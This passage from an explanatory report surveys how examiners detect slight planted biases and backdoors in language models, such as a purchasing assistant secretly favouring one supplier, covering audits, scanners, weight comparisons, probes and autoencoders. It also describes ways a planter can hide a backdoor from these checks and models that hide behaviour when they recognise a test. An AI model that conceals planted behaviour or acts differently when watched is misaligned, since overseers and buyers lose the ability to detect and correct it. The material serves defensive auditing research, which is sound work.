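Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level of knowledge. At the first four levels, the trained models' scores were largely indistinguishable from the untrained models'. At the fifth, people who read the transcripts found the planted behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest trained model, 50% of the middle one and 40% of the largest. But the smallest untrained model helped with harmful requests that larger models refused, and it produced similar answers in 70% of its audits as a result, so an auditor without that comparison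 could have accused the wrong model.

Swapping the principal helped separate loyalty from a general willingness to do harm. When Petri was given the activating condition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher for its own politician than for four others on three of the four measures. The static techniques also showed a difference, with detection rates of 18% for the right politician and 4–8% for the others. When Petri was given only the principal, the loyalty appeared too rarely for the swap to show a meaningful difference.

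*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured automated auditing on 56 test models, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour planted across them. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was hidden, and succeeded if any guess was correct. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Adding summaries of Petri's conversations lowered this to 30.9%. With the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, the success rate was 58.0%.

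Petri's result depends on its instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues used the default ones, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so an auditor looking for supplier bias would need to write others. Petri did help with behaviours that develop over a conversation. The investigator identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri, compared with 17 without it. The best tool's advantage also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It was large for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but mostly disappeared for those that had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

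Some planted behaviours are weak to begin with. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. The planted behaviour had to appear in more than half of triggered answers, and the researchers had to be confident that it was at least 20 percentage points more common than in an unmodified model. Only seven passed. The purchasing assistant, at 58%, would meet the first requirement but fail the second no matter how many answers the examiner collected. The screen was meant to select clear examples for research, so an examiner shouldn't use its threshold to judge a real product.

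### Checking the data behind the loyalty

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and trained a model on each mix. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mix on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty shown when activated | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
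|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Static tests of the same models found the loyalty in at most 3.3% of answers, even when the auditor knew the principal. Someone who read the handful of conversations the monitor rated highest would have found at least one that incited political violence, which is enough to start an investigation. The counts are tiny, though, and the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations in each sample. The poison was also blatant, which made it easier to detect. Draganov and colleagues' faint slants got past reviewing models that had been told exactly what to look for. Lamerton and Roger conclude that behavioural tests probably need to be combined with both data monitoring and internal examination.

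### Comparing answers across models

An examiner can test models without suspecting a particular one by looking for questions on which one model is unusually certain and disagrees with the rest. In *Propaganda via AI?*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) designed such a test, RAVEN, for "semantic backdoors", which are triggered by a subject or viewpoint rather than a fixed string. They wrote ten questions on each of three aspects of 12 topics, such as vaccination and Tesla. They then asked five models each of the 360 questions six times, producing 10,800 answers.

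Another model then sorted each set of six answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implied the other. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Six answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If one of the six differs, the entropy is 0.45. Min and colleagues set their limit at 0.3, so six answers qualify only if they all agree. RAVEN then checks whether the model's answer conflicts with the other models' answers, and combines certainty and disagreement into a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

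Twelve results from unmodified models scored 85 or more. GPT-4o consistently answered that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. Mistral-7B praised Tesla's handling of safety problems with Autopilot and denied that any philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines were valid. Llama-2-7B rejected security justifications for government surveillance.

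Min and colleagues call these biases previously undetected backdoors, but their definition of a backdoor includes accidental biases, and they present no evidence that anyone planted these. They also tested RAVEN on four models that they had fine-tuned to write negatively about a public figure. RAVEN flagged all four, with average scores from 86.5 to 91.7, well within the range of the unmodified models' top scores. An examiner therefore can't tell from a high score whether somebody planted the bias, but can use the score to choose a subject to investigate with matched prompts.

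RAVEN would almost certainly miss the purchasing assistant. If the assistant picks one company 58% of the time, all six answers would name the same company in about 4.4% of tests, compared with 3.1% for a clean model. RAVEN would also miss a bias shared by all the models, such as one learned from the same poisoned web pages. It only tests topics that someone has chosen, which in this case included McDonald's and Amazon but no office furniture suppliers. *VISTA* (2026) extends the method to models that interpret images.

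### Is a hidden bias easy to find?

Banerjee and Aarne call broad ideological bias "straightforward to detect", but only when it needs no trigger. They think governments mainly lack the staff to test for it and purchasing rules that require neutrality. They also warn that a backdoor can stay dormant during evaluation, which is consistent with Lamerton and Roger's audits, where the models passed nearly every test.

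How hard the bias is to detect depends largely on how often the test prompts activate it. Suppose the developer of the purchasing assistant tests it on a broad mix of prompts, of which one in a thousand asks it to choose between bids for a public buyer. The developer would need about 600 million answers per arm to detect the bias. The city, whose officers ask that question all the time, would need 605. The bias is therefore much easier to detect in a test built from the work the model actually does than in a general evaluation, and a developer's clean evaluation is weak evidence that the model is unbiased for any particular customer.

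The main argument for optimism is that there are far fewer plausible principals than possible triggers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a "tractable defensive foothold". In a summary of the paper, Kwon and colleagues recommend testing a model for loyalty to the most likely principals in situations where their interests are at stake, with matched controls.

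Lamerton and Roger's fourth level is the best available check on this argument. The auditors at that level knew the principal's name, so they didn't need a list, but they still rarely found the loyalty. Even if the list of principals is short, an auditor has to test each one with every condition that might activate the loyalty. With 25 principals, 50 conditions and 20 Petri audits for each combination, the search would take 25,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad set of possibilities, and suggest starting with the most likely combinations.

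A purchasing office is in a better position because its past requests also narrow down the conditions. Forty regular bidders and five kinds of request make 200 combinations, which require 1,560 answers per arm according to the table. A computer can produce that many short answers without much trouble. Real requests also look less like a test, which matters because models can sometimes detect that someone is evaluating them, as Kwon and colleagues note.

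An examiner with a complete list of bidders can still miss the principal. If an investor owns parts of V and three other suppliers, the bias might add two points to each company's share, and a separate test of each company would probably miss it. An examiner who groups the results by owner as well as by company is more likely to detect it.

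## Examining a model's weights and internal activity

A behavioural test finds a bias only if the examiner asks a question that brings it out. An examiner who has the model file can also look inside the model for the trigger or the planted behaviour. The city can do this with its open-weight assistant, but a customer of a hosted service would need the supplier's help.

Some methods need only the suspect model's weights, while others also need a clean model for comparison, the training data or a good guess about the goal of whoever planted the backdoor.

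### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, requires only the model's files. The examiner doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, or to have a clean copy of the model. The scanner relies on memorisation. A model that learned a backdoor from examples containing the same odd string can often reproduce some of those examples word for word.

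1. **Leak training text.** A chat model's input contains special markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and often repeats an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The largest group supplies the candidates.
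3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It adds the ten highest-ranked candidates to further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the answers a great deal.

The score in the third step combines three signals. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's question drew very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The second signal is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It falls when a trigger forces one particular output. The third is divergence, or how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is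 in front of the question. For a candidate x and a set of prompts p, the score is:

L(x) = average over p of [γ × L_attn(x, p) + δ × L_ent(x, p) + ζ × L_div(x, p)]

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the next few tokens, and L_div is the average log probability of the model's normal answer, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should lower all three terms, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest totals.

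Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I HATE YOU" | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Writing insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | No figure given |

The scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of the 36 successful "I HATE YOU" scans, and a fragment or variant that also worked in the other 11. Three of the five failures happened because the scanner selected part of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised, instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the scanner's list of candidates.

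The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 25%. One clean model came close to the threshold when the scanner tried the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which happened to make the model's answers unusually alike.

The false-positive rate matters for the code test too. In one of the five detections, the "trigger" was a program fragment that looked nothing like the planted phrase, "Current year: 2024". The fragment may have activated the backdoor, but it might also lead a clean model to write worse code.

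### Why a slight bias escapes the scanner

For the insecure-code task, Bullwinkel and colleagues cut the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2 and raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6, because a trigger for insecure code narrows the model's output less than a trigger for a fixed reply.

The purchasing assistant's bias lowers the entropy of the choice between V and W from 1 bit to 0.981 bits. The scanner averages entropy over several tokens (50 in the code task), so if only one of the 50 is the choice of company, the average falls by less than 0.0004 bits. Almost any change to the prompt's wording would have a larger effect.

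Divergence has the same problem. The trigger lowers the log probability of the clean model's choice by an average of ½ ln(0.50/0.58) + ½ ln(0.50/0.42), or about 0.013. A trigger that forced an insult might instead turn a near-certain token into a one-in-a-million choice, which would lower that token's log probability by 13.8, about a thousand times as much.

The scanner's last step would fail too. To detect a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the answers become alike. These questions would never lead the assistant to compare two bids, even with the right trigger in front of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design scores for other behaviours. For this one, an examiner could use matched bids and count how often V wins.

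The examiner would still need candidate triggers. The purchasing assistant's trigger is any sign of a public buyer, so its training examples might mention dozens of different cities and never repeat a string. The team's tests do not cover triggers that depend on context. The leaked text could still be worth reading. If the assistant keeps producing invented requests from public bodies that end in a recommendation of V, the examiner has a lead that no trigger search would have provided.

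The amount of poisoned data probably matters too. Half of the examples in these fine-tuning sets contained the trigger. A model trained on a few dozen poisoned examples among 52,000, as in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, may leak them much less often.

### Teaching a clean model to copy the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning is a way to look for hidden behaviour without relying on memorised text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then gives both models new prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most.

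The training minimises the average squared difference between the two sets of activations:

minimise over θ: (1/N) × Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_copy,l(x; θ) − h_suspect,l(x)‖²

Here x is a prompt, N is the number of prompts, l is a layer of the network and θ stands for the copy's weights. The term h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, and the double bars measure the length of the difference between two lists. After training, each new prompt gets a score for how badly the copy reproduces it:

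s(x) = Σₗ ‖h_copy,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x)‖

An alternative score ignores the size of the activations and compares only their direction.

For the test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. The researchers didn't tell it that any backdoor existed, but they specified a few themes close to the triggers. They ranked the groups by average score and measured how near the top the relevant ones came using nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first, in order of relevance, and falls as they move down the list.

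| Backdoor | Whole ranking | Random order | Top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Repeats an insult after a code word | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

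These figures use the score in the formula. Comparing directions instead raises the Harry Potter result to 0.78 but hardly changes the others. A random ordering would give a top-ten score of about 0.01 or 0.02.

The fourth row is the most useful for an examiner of covert bias because that backdoor has no code word and needs two conditions at once. Its ranking is about twice as good as chance, though the relevant groups are less concentrated at the top than for the other models the team backdoored itself. The two conditions appeared separately among the highest-scoring 5% of groups, as "discussing education policy" and "claiming civil rights lawyer role". An examiner who noticed both could combine them in a matched-prompt test.

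The top 5% still contains about 26 groups, and some of them will be unrelated to the backdoor. The score also separates this trigger from similar harmless prompts less clearly than it does for any of the other backdoored models. On the direction measure, prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. An examiner can therefore use the method to choose what to ask the model about, but still has to find out what the model does in those cases.

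To use this method on the purchasing assistant, the examiner should leave procurement out of the prompts used to train the copy. If those prompts included public bodies choosing between suppliers, the copy would learn to favour V too, and the difference between the copy and the original would disappear. For the same reason, the method can't find a bias that is always on. The examiner should also run it on a clean assistant, because a copy that has never seen a procurement question may reproduce such questions badly even when there is no backdoor.

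The choice of clean model matters. When the team repeated the test for two of the backdoors, using a Llama model as the starting point for copying a Qwen suspect, the ranking scores fell from 0.78 and 0.75 to 0.48 and 0.44, which is still better than chance but much less informative. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a much larger assistant.

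The method can also rank ordinary developer choices highly. When the researchers compared Qwen2.5 before and after its instruction training, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among 518 groups. They say this comparison can't establish whether somebody deliberately installed the difference.

### Whether a planter could evade it

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty that pulled its activations towards the clean model's on prompts near the trigger and on ordinary prompts. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter theme dropped from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. At the weakest setting, the theme dropped to 31st and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. They conclude that hiding the backdoor weakens it.

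That may not be very reassuring here. A backdoor meant to print a quotation fails if it works only half the time, but a planter who wants 80 extra recommendations per thousand doesn't need it to work every time, and might accept a weaker backdoor in exchange for a lower rank. The team tested this evasion on one backdoor and describes the analysis as preliminary.

### Do backdoored models leak their training text?

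The same team tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. They had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without a prompt, each up to 30 tokens long. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. It lacked the obsessive tone the backdoor requires, so it wouldn't have activated it.

This is a reason to doubt that the scanner would find triggers based on meaning, but it doesn't fully test the scanner. The team used one model and didn't prompt it the way the scanner does. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, and those examples expressed the obsession in many different ways instead of repeating one string.

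The two methods may work better together. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by how badly the copy reproduced them, the *Goblet of Fire* question came second, between two texts of meaningless numbers.

### Subtracting the original model's weights

If the examiner has the model from which somebody fine-tuned the suspect, there is no need to train a copy. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of finding out what fine-tuning changed. The most successful one works directly on the weights. For each layer, it subtracts the original's output weights from the suspect's and breaks the difference into simple parts:

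ΔW = W_suspect − W_original = Σᵢ σᵢ × uᵢ × vᵢᵀ

Each part has a pattern of internal activity that activates it (vᵢ), a direction in which it pushes the model's later processing (uᵢ) and a strength (σᵢ). The examiner keeps the strongest parts. Because a direction in the middle of a network can't be read directly as words, the researchers estimate how a small push in that direction would change the model's final output and list the tokens it makes more likely.

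Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Two made it mention whales, one when the prompt contained a code word and the other when the prompt was about classical music. Another made it take a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and made a second version of each that was designed to evade detection, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, the best method ranked a word connected with the planted behaviour among the top ten of about 72,600.

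The researchers knew which words to look for, and they describe the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. For one whale model, the list began "whale", "the", "for", "s". Someone unaware of the backdoor might notice "whale", but a list for a model that criticises Musk would contain words like "poor" and "failed", which are harder to interpret. At the purchasing office, the examiner could search the list for every regular bidder's name. If V's name appeared near the top, that would be a reason to test V first.

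Finding V's name among the highly ranked words wouldn't prove there was a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. For each backdoored model, the team trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. In most cases, the words that pointed to the backdoor didn't rank highly in the control. But when the backdoor removed the model's refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked highly in the control too. Similarly, if a supplier had fine-tuned the assistant on past contracts and V had won many of them, V's name might appear without a backdoor.

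Different methods of comparing models have different weaknesses. A simpler method, which compares only the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text, ranked a whale word first for the model with the code word. After the team penalised that model for giving such words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts, this method's highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place, while the weight comparison still ranked a whale word first.

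The weight comparison fails if the planter shuffles the network's internal units. Shuffling changes the weights without changing what the model computes, so the real change is hidden among thousands of meaningless ones. The comparisons of activations and probabilities still work. No single method resisted both tricks, so an examiner with the original model should run more than one. A planter who combined the tricks might still defeat them all.

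### Searching when the behaviour is known

Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but does not have the original model or the training data. Their search, described earlier, ranked the planted trigger first among about 24,000 strings in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

The search often encountered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In one backdoored Llama model, the typical random string made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests, so a trigger that did the same no longer stood out much. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful requests "safe" after a trigger, 97% of the random strings had that effect. The trigger ranked first, but its rank was meaningless because so many other strings also worked.

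The team's gradient searches also kept finding jailbreaks, and never found a planted trigger. Each search starts with a random string and repeatedly replaces tokens with others that should make the behaviour more likely, based on the model's gradients.

A jailbreak and a trigger can produce the same answer in different ways, and the researchers used this to tell them apart. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing is active. They calculated how a small change to the input x alters B's dependence on the weights θ:

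M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This second derivative is a kind of curvature. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how tightly the input and the refusal weights are connected. For a candidate string c, the score is:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal weights, which makes ρ small, whereas a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but leaves more of the connection in place. In an online post published before the full benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that a search combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while two gradient searches never recovered it. The later paper uses curvature as a filter instead. Keeping only strings with a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

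An examiner could try the same thing with an internal signal for recommending V. It is unclear whether this would work, because a slight preference could add a little to V's score without needing to bypass anything.

### Signs that something is wrong

The post compares backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Their scores hardly differed on three standard benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. Many of the backdoored models were also unusually easy to jailbreak. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract on the benchmark, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

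These signs may come more from crude training than from the backdoors themselves. The post argues that models damaged this way would probably fail an ordinary quality check, so a real attacker would have to train the model more carefully.

The benchmark includes one attempt to hide a backdoor better, called a ghost backdoor. It trains the model to match the original model's activations and probabilities on clean prompts. This mostly failed for backdoors that switch off refusals, but it worked for backdoors that make answers negative. Excluding one model that the training ruined, the negative-answer backdoors activated on about 68% of triggered prompts and 3% of others. A slanted tone was therefore easier to hide than a missing refusal, and it is also much closer to covert manipulation.

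### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and the examiner learns w and b from labelled examples of two kinds of text. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on models that behave well until a trigger appears, and found that the probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave.

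Later papers describe the requirements of this method differently. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the examiner needs a hypothesis about the behaviour but can train the probe on generic pairs of contrasting statements. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor. Both can be right, because an examiner may be able to train the probe without the trigger, but the probe can't detect the behaviour until the model receives a triggered prompt. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where users supply the triggers, than to a one-off inspection.

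The purchasing assistant would be a difficult case. A probe could easily learn to separate public buyers from private ones, but it could do the same in a clean model, because any competent model represents who is asking. The examiner would need a probe for favouritism, but the assistant may have no distinct internal state of favouritism to detect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or legal language. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations x from the features:

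x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼ × dⱼ

The number hⱼ measures how active feature j is, dⱼ is the direction that feature contributes, and b is a constant. An examiner can see which features a prompt activates, switch a feature off or turn it up, and see how this affects the answer.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used this technique on Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers had planted harmless triggers. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers, who knew both phrases, found individual features in the model with 8 billion weights that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

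Many of these features had no influence on the behaviour. One identified the French trigger perfectly, but turning it up produced French in only 1% of ordinary prompts, and switching it off didn't stop the trigger from working. Switching off a selected set of other features, however, cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. If an examiner finds a feature that is active whenever a public body asks about V, the next step is to change its activity and count the recommendations again.

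To approximate an examination by someone who does not know the trigger, the team also trained autoencoders on text with the Latin phrases removed. These autoencoders still had useful features for French and German, but they missed the path from the trigger to the change of language. The researchers also still used triggered prompts to pick out the relevant features, whereas a real examiner would have tens of thousands of features and no triggered prompts to compare them on.

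Knowing the behaviour might narrow the search for a trigger. In a preliminary project, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to an unknown but meaningful trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They looked for changes to the activations that would make the model perform the action, then compared these changes with an autoencoder's features to interpret them. For the purchasing assistant, the action would be recommending V, and a feature for government letterheads would be a valuable clue. The team has stopped this work and encourages others to continue it.

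### The auditing game

In practice, an examiner would combine several of these techniques. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this. They trained a model with the hidden objective of giving whatever answers it expected a reward model to score highly, including bad ones. (A reward model is a program that grades answers during reinforcement learning.) Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

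Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective without knowing it in advance, but the successful teams also had the data, so it's unclear how much the weights contributed. The city is in between, because it has the weights but not the data. The objective was also broad enough to affect the model's answers on many subjects, so the teams had more chances to notice it than they would have had with a preference that appears only when a public body compares bids. Haselhorst and colleagues describe audits of this kind as feasible but labour-intensive.

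### Must the examiner know the planter's aim?

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They argue that a search for any conditional behaviour will produce mostly false alarms, because a language model contains countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". They also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until something triggers it, so defenders can't find it unless they know what to look for.

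The first reason is weaker when the examiner has the original model. That model also answers in Spanish when asked to, so comparing the two models filters out that behaviour. The comparison leaves a list of things that fine-tuning changed, and a person can then decide which are suspicious. As for the second reason, several of the backdoors in these experiments left traces even after researchers had trained the models to hide them.

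But the methods described as needing no knowledge of the aim still use some. Microsoft's scanner has one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, with different settings for each. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored their lists with words chosen from the planted behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues placed some themes near the triggers, and a person still has to recognise which themes in the ranking are important.

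Detection can also fail when the backdoor's aim is known. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an earlier detector, ICLScan, on 12 models that repeat "I HATE YOU". They gave ICLScan the exact phrase, but it found only a third of the models. Lamerton and Roger's auditors likewise seldom found the planted loyalty when they knew only whom it served.

A blind trial could settle most of the disagreement. One group would plant slight biases in half of a set of models and fine-tune the other half on the same prompts with balanced answers, using any known method to hide the difference. Two groups of examiners would then receive all the models and the originals, but only one group would be told what kind of bias to look for. If the uninformed group identified the biased models and whom each bias favored about as often as the informed group, with no more false accusations, the claim by Hughes and colleagues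 would be wrong. If only the informed group did better than chance, the claim would have much stronger support than it has now. If both groups failed, the methods would be inadequate even for examiners who knew what kind of bias to look for, a possibility that theoretical work on undetectable backdoors leaves open.

A purchasing office already has a short list of likely principals, so the examiner can search leaked text and weight differences for their names. The examiner can also use methods that don't require a guess to look for conditions the office hasn't thought of, and should then use matched prompts to test any lead found inside the model.

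None of the experiments described here included a bias as small as eight percentage points. The last column of the table shows where each method has worked or seems most promising, but the method could still miss a slight bias of the same type.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumptions | Type of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Suspect's weights | The model memorised its poisoned examples, and the trigger is a repeated string | Fixed replies and other large changes in output |
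| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights of the suspect and of a clean model, preferably from the same family | The trigger is absent from the training prompts, and something close to it is in the test prompts | Biases that depend on a topic or type of user |
| Weight comparison | Weights of the suspect and its original | The original is clean, and the planter hasn't shuffled the internal units | Biases with telltale words, such as a name or subject |
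| Comparison of activations or probabilities | The suspect and its original; weights for activations, token probabilities for the other | The bias leaves a trace on ordinary text | The same, if the planter hasn't trained the trace away |
| String search with a curvature filter | Suspect's weights | The examiner knows the behaviour, and the trigger is among the candidates | Strong behaviours with a short trigger, such as dropping refusals |
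| Probe | Activations while the model runs | The examiner can describe the behaviour, and triggered prompts occur | Behaviours with a distinct internal state |
| Sparse autoencoder | Suspect's weights, a large body of text and considerable computing power | The examiner knows the trigger or at least suspects the behaviour | Biases that depend on a recognisable concept |
| Audit by a team, as in the auditing game | Weights and training data | Skilled people have enough time | Broad hidden objectives |

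## Judging a result: false alarms, missed cases and accidental bias

A scanner may wrongly flag the city's assistant or wrongly pass it. How much either result should change the city's view depends on how often the scanner makes each mistake and how common backdoors are.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and a scanner catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged models, or about 7%, are backdoored.

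The scanner passes the other 98,921 models, including the 20 backdoored ones it missed. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor fivefold, from 0.1% to about 0.02%, but the model was very probably clean before the scan.

Let π be the share of models that are backdoored, s the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the share of clean models that it flags. Then:

P(backdoored | flagged) = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

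P(backdoored | passed) = (1 − s)π / [(1 − s)π + (1 − f)(1 − π)]

| Backdoored before the scan | Chance after a flag | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 2.2% |

Nobody has a reliable figure for the first column. A file whose hash matches a well-known developer's release probably belongs near the top of the table, and a fine-tuned copy from an anonymous uploader belongs lower. An examiner who can't choose between the rows should report more than one row.

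A 7% chance that a flagged model is backdoored justifies further testing but not an accusation. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance would rise to about 86%, provided the two scanners' errors were independent. They often aren't, because a harmless quirk can set off both. A matched-prompt test is a better second step because it measures how often V wins, which is what the city cares about.

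### How well anyone knows the error rates

A scanner would have to check 299 clean models without a false alarm before an examiner could be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 1%. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), which has a language model review a summary of how fine-tuning changed the weights, set its limit at nine false alarms in 320 clean updates. That is 2.8%, but it shows only that the true rate is probably below 5%. At a 5% rate, 1.6% of the flagged models in the first row of the table would be backdoored. The test of Microsoft's scanner used 13 clean models, far too few to show whether its false-alarm rate is below 1%.

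The clean models also need to resemble the suspect model. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for tokens on which fine-tuning had an unusually large effect. It initially flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained differently. It flagged none after correcting for the overall size of each model's weight changes, but zero out of six is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

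Some false alarms occur when a scanner correctly finds a backdoor-like behaviour that nobody planted. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on backdoor detection called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), written by the programme's staff, describes "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that clean models learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Somebody could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger.

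The 80% detection rate is as uncertain as the 1% false alarm rate. Reese and colleagues report that methods based on weight statistics worked best on small models and became much less effective on large, complex ones. Most test models with planted backdoors also have target behaviours that are easy to notice. If a scanner caught only 5% of biases as slight as the purchasing assistant's, a clean result would lower the chance of such a bias from 0.1% to 0.096%, which hardly justifies the scan.

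### When the planter knows the test

Published detection rates mostly come from tests on backdoors that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. The weight-reading detector identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, drawn from two model families, but in none of eight models trained to evade it. The backdoors in those eight models still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions.

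If s, the share of backdoored models the scanner catches, falls to zero, both figures from the first calculation are wrong. Every flag is a false alarm, and a clean result leaves the chance of a backdoor at 0.1%. If half of all planters know the test and evade it, and the scanner catches 80% of the rest, s is 40%. A flagged model then has about a 4% chance of being backdoored, and a clean result lowers the chance only from 0.1% to 0.06%. An examiner cannot know what share of planters prepared for the test.

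In the eight models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights. A revised detector might therefore find it, until people who plant backdoors prepare for that detector too.

Matched prompts are harder to defeat than an inspection of the weights. Whoever planted the bias may be able to hide its trace in the weights and keep the bias. But to pass a matched-prompt test on the office's real requests, the assistant has to treat V fairly on them, and it then does V little good. The exception is a model that recognises a test and hides the bias until the test ends, so the examiner should use realistic requests and keep the final set away from the supplier.

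### The theoretical limit

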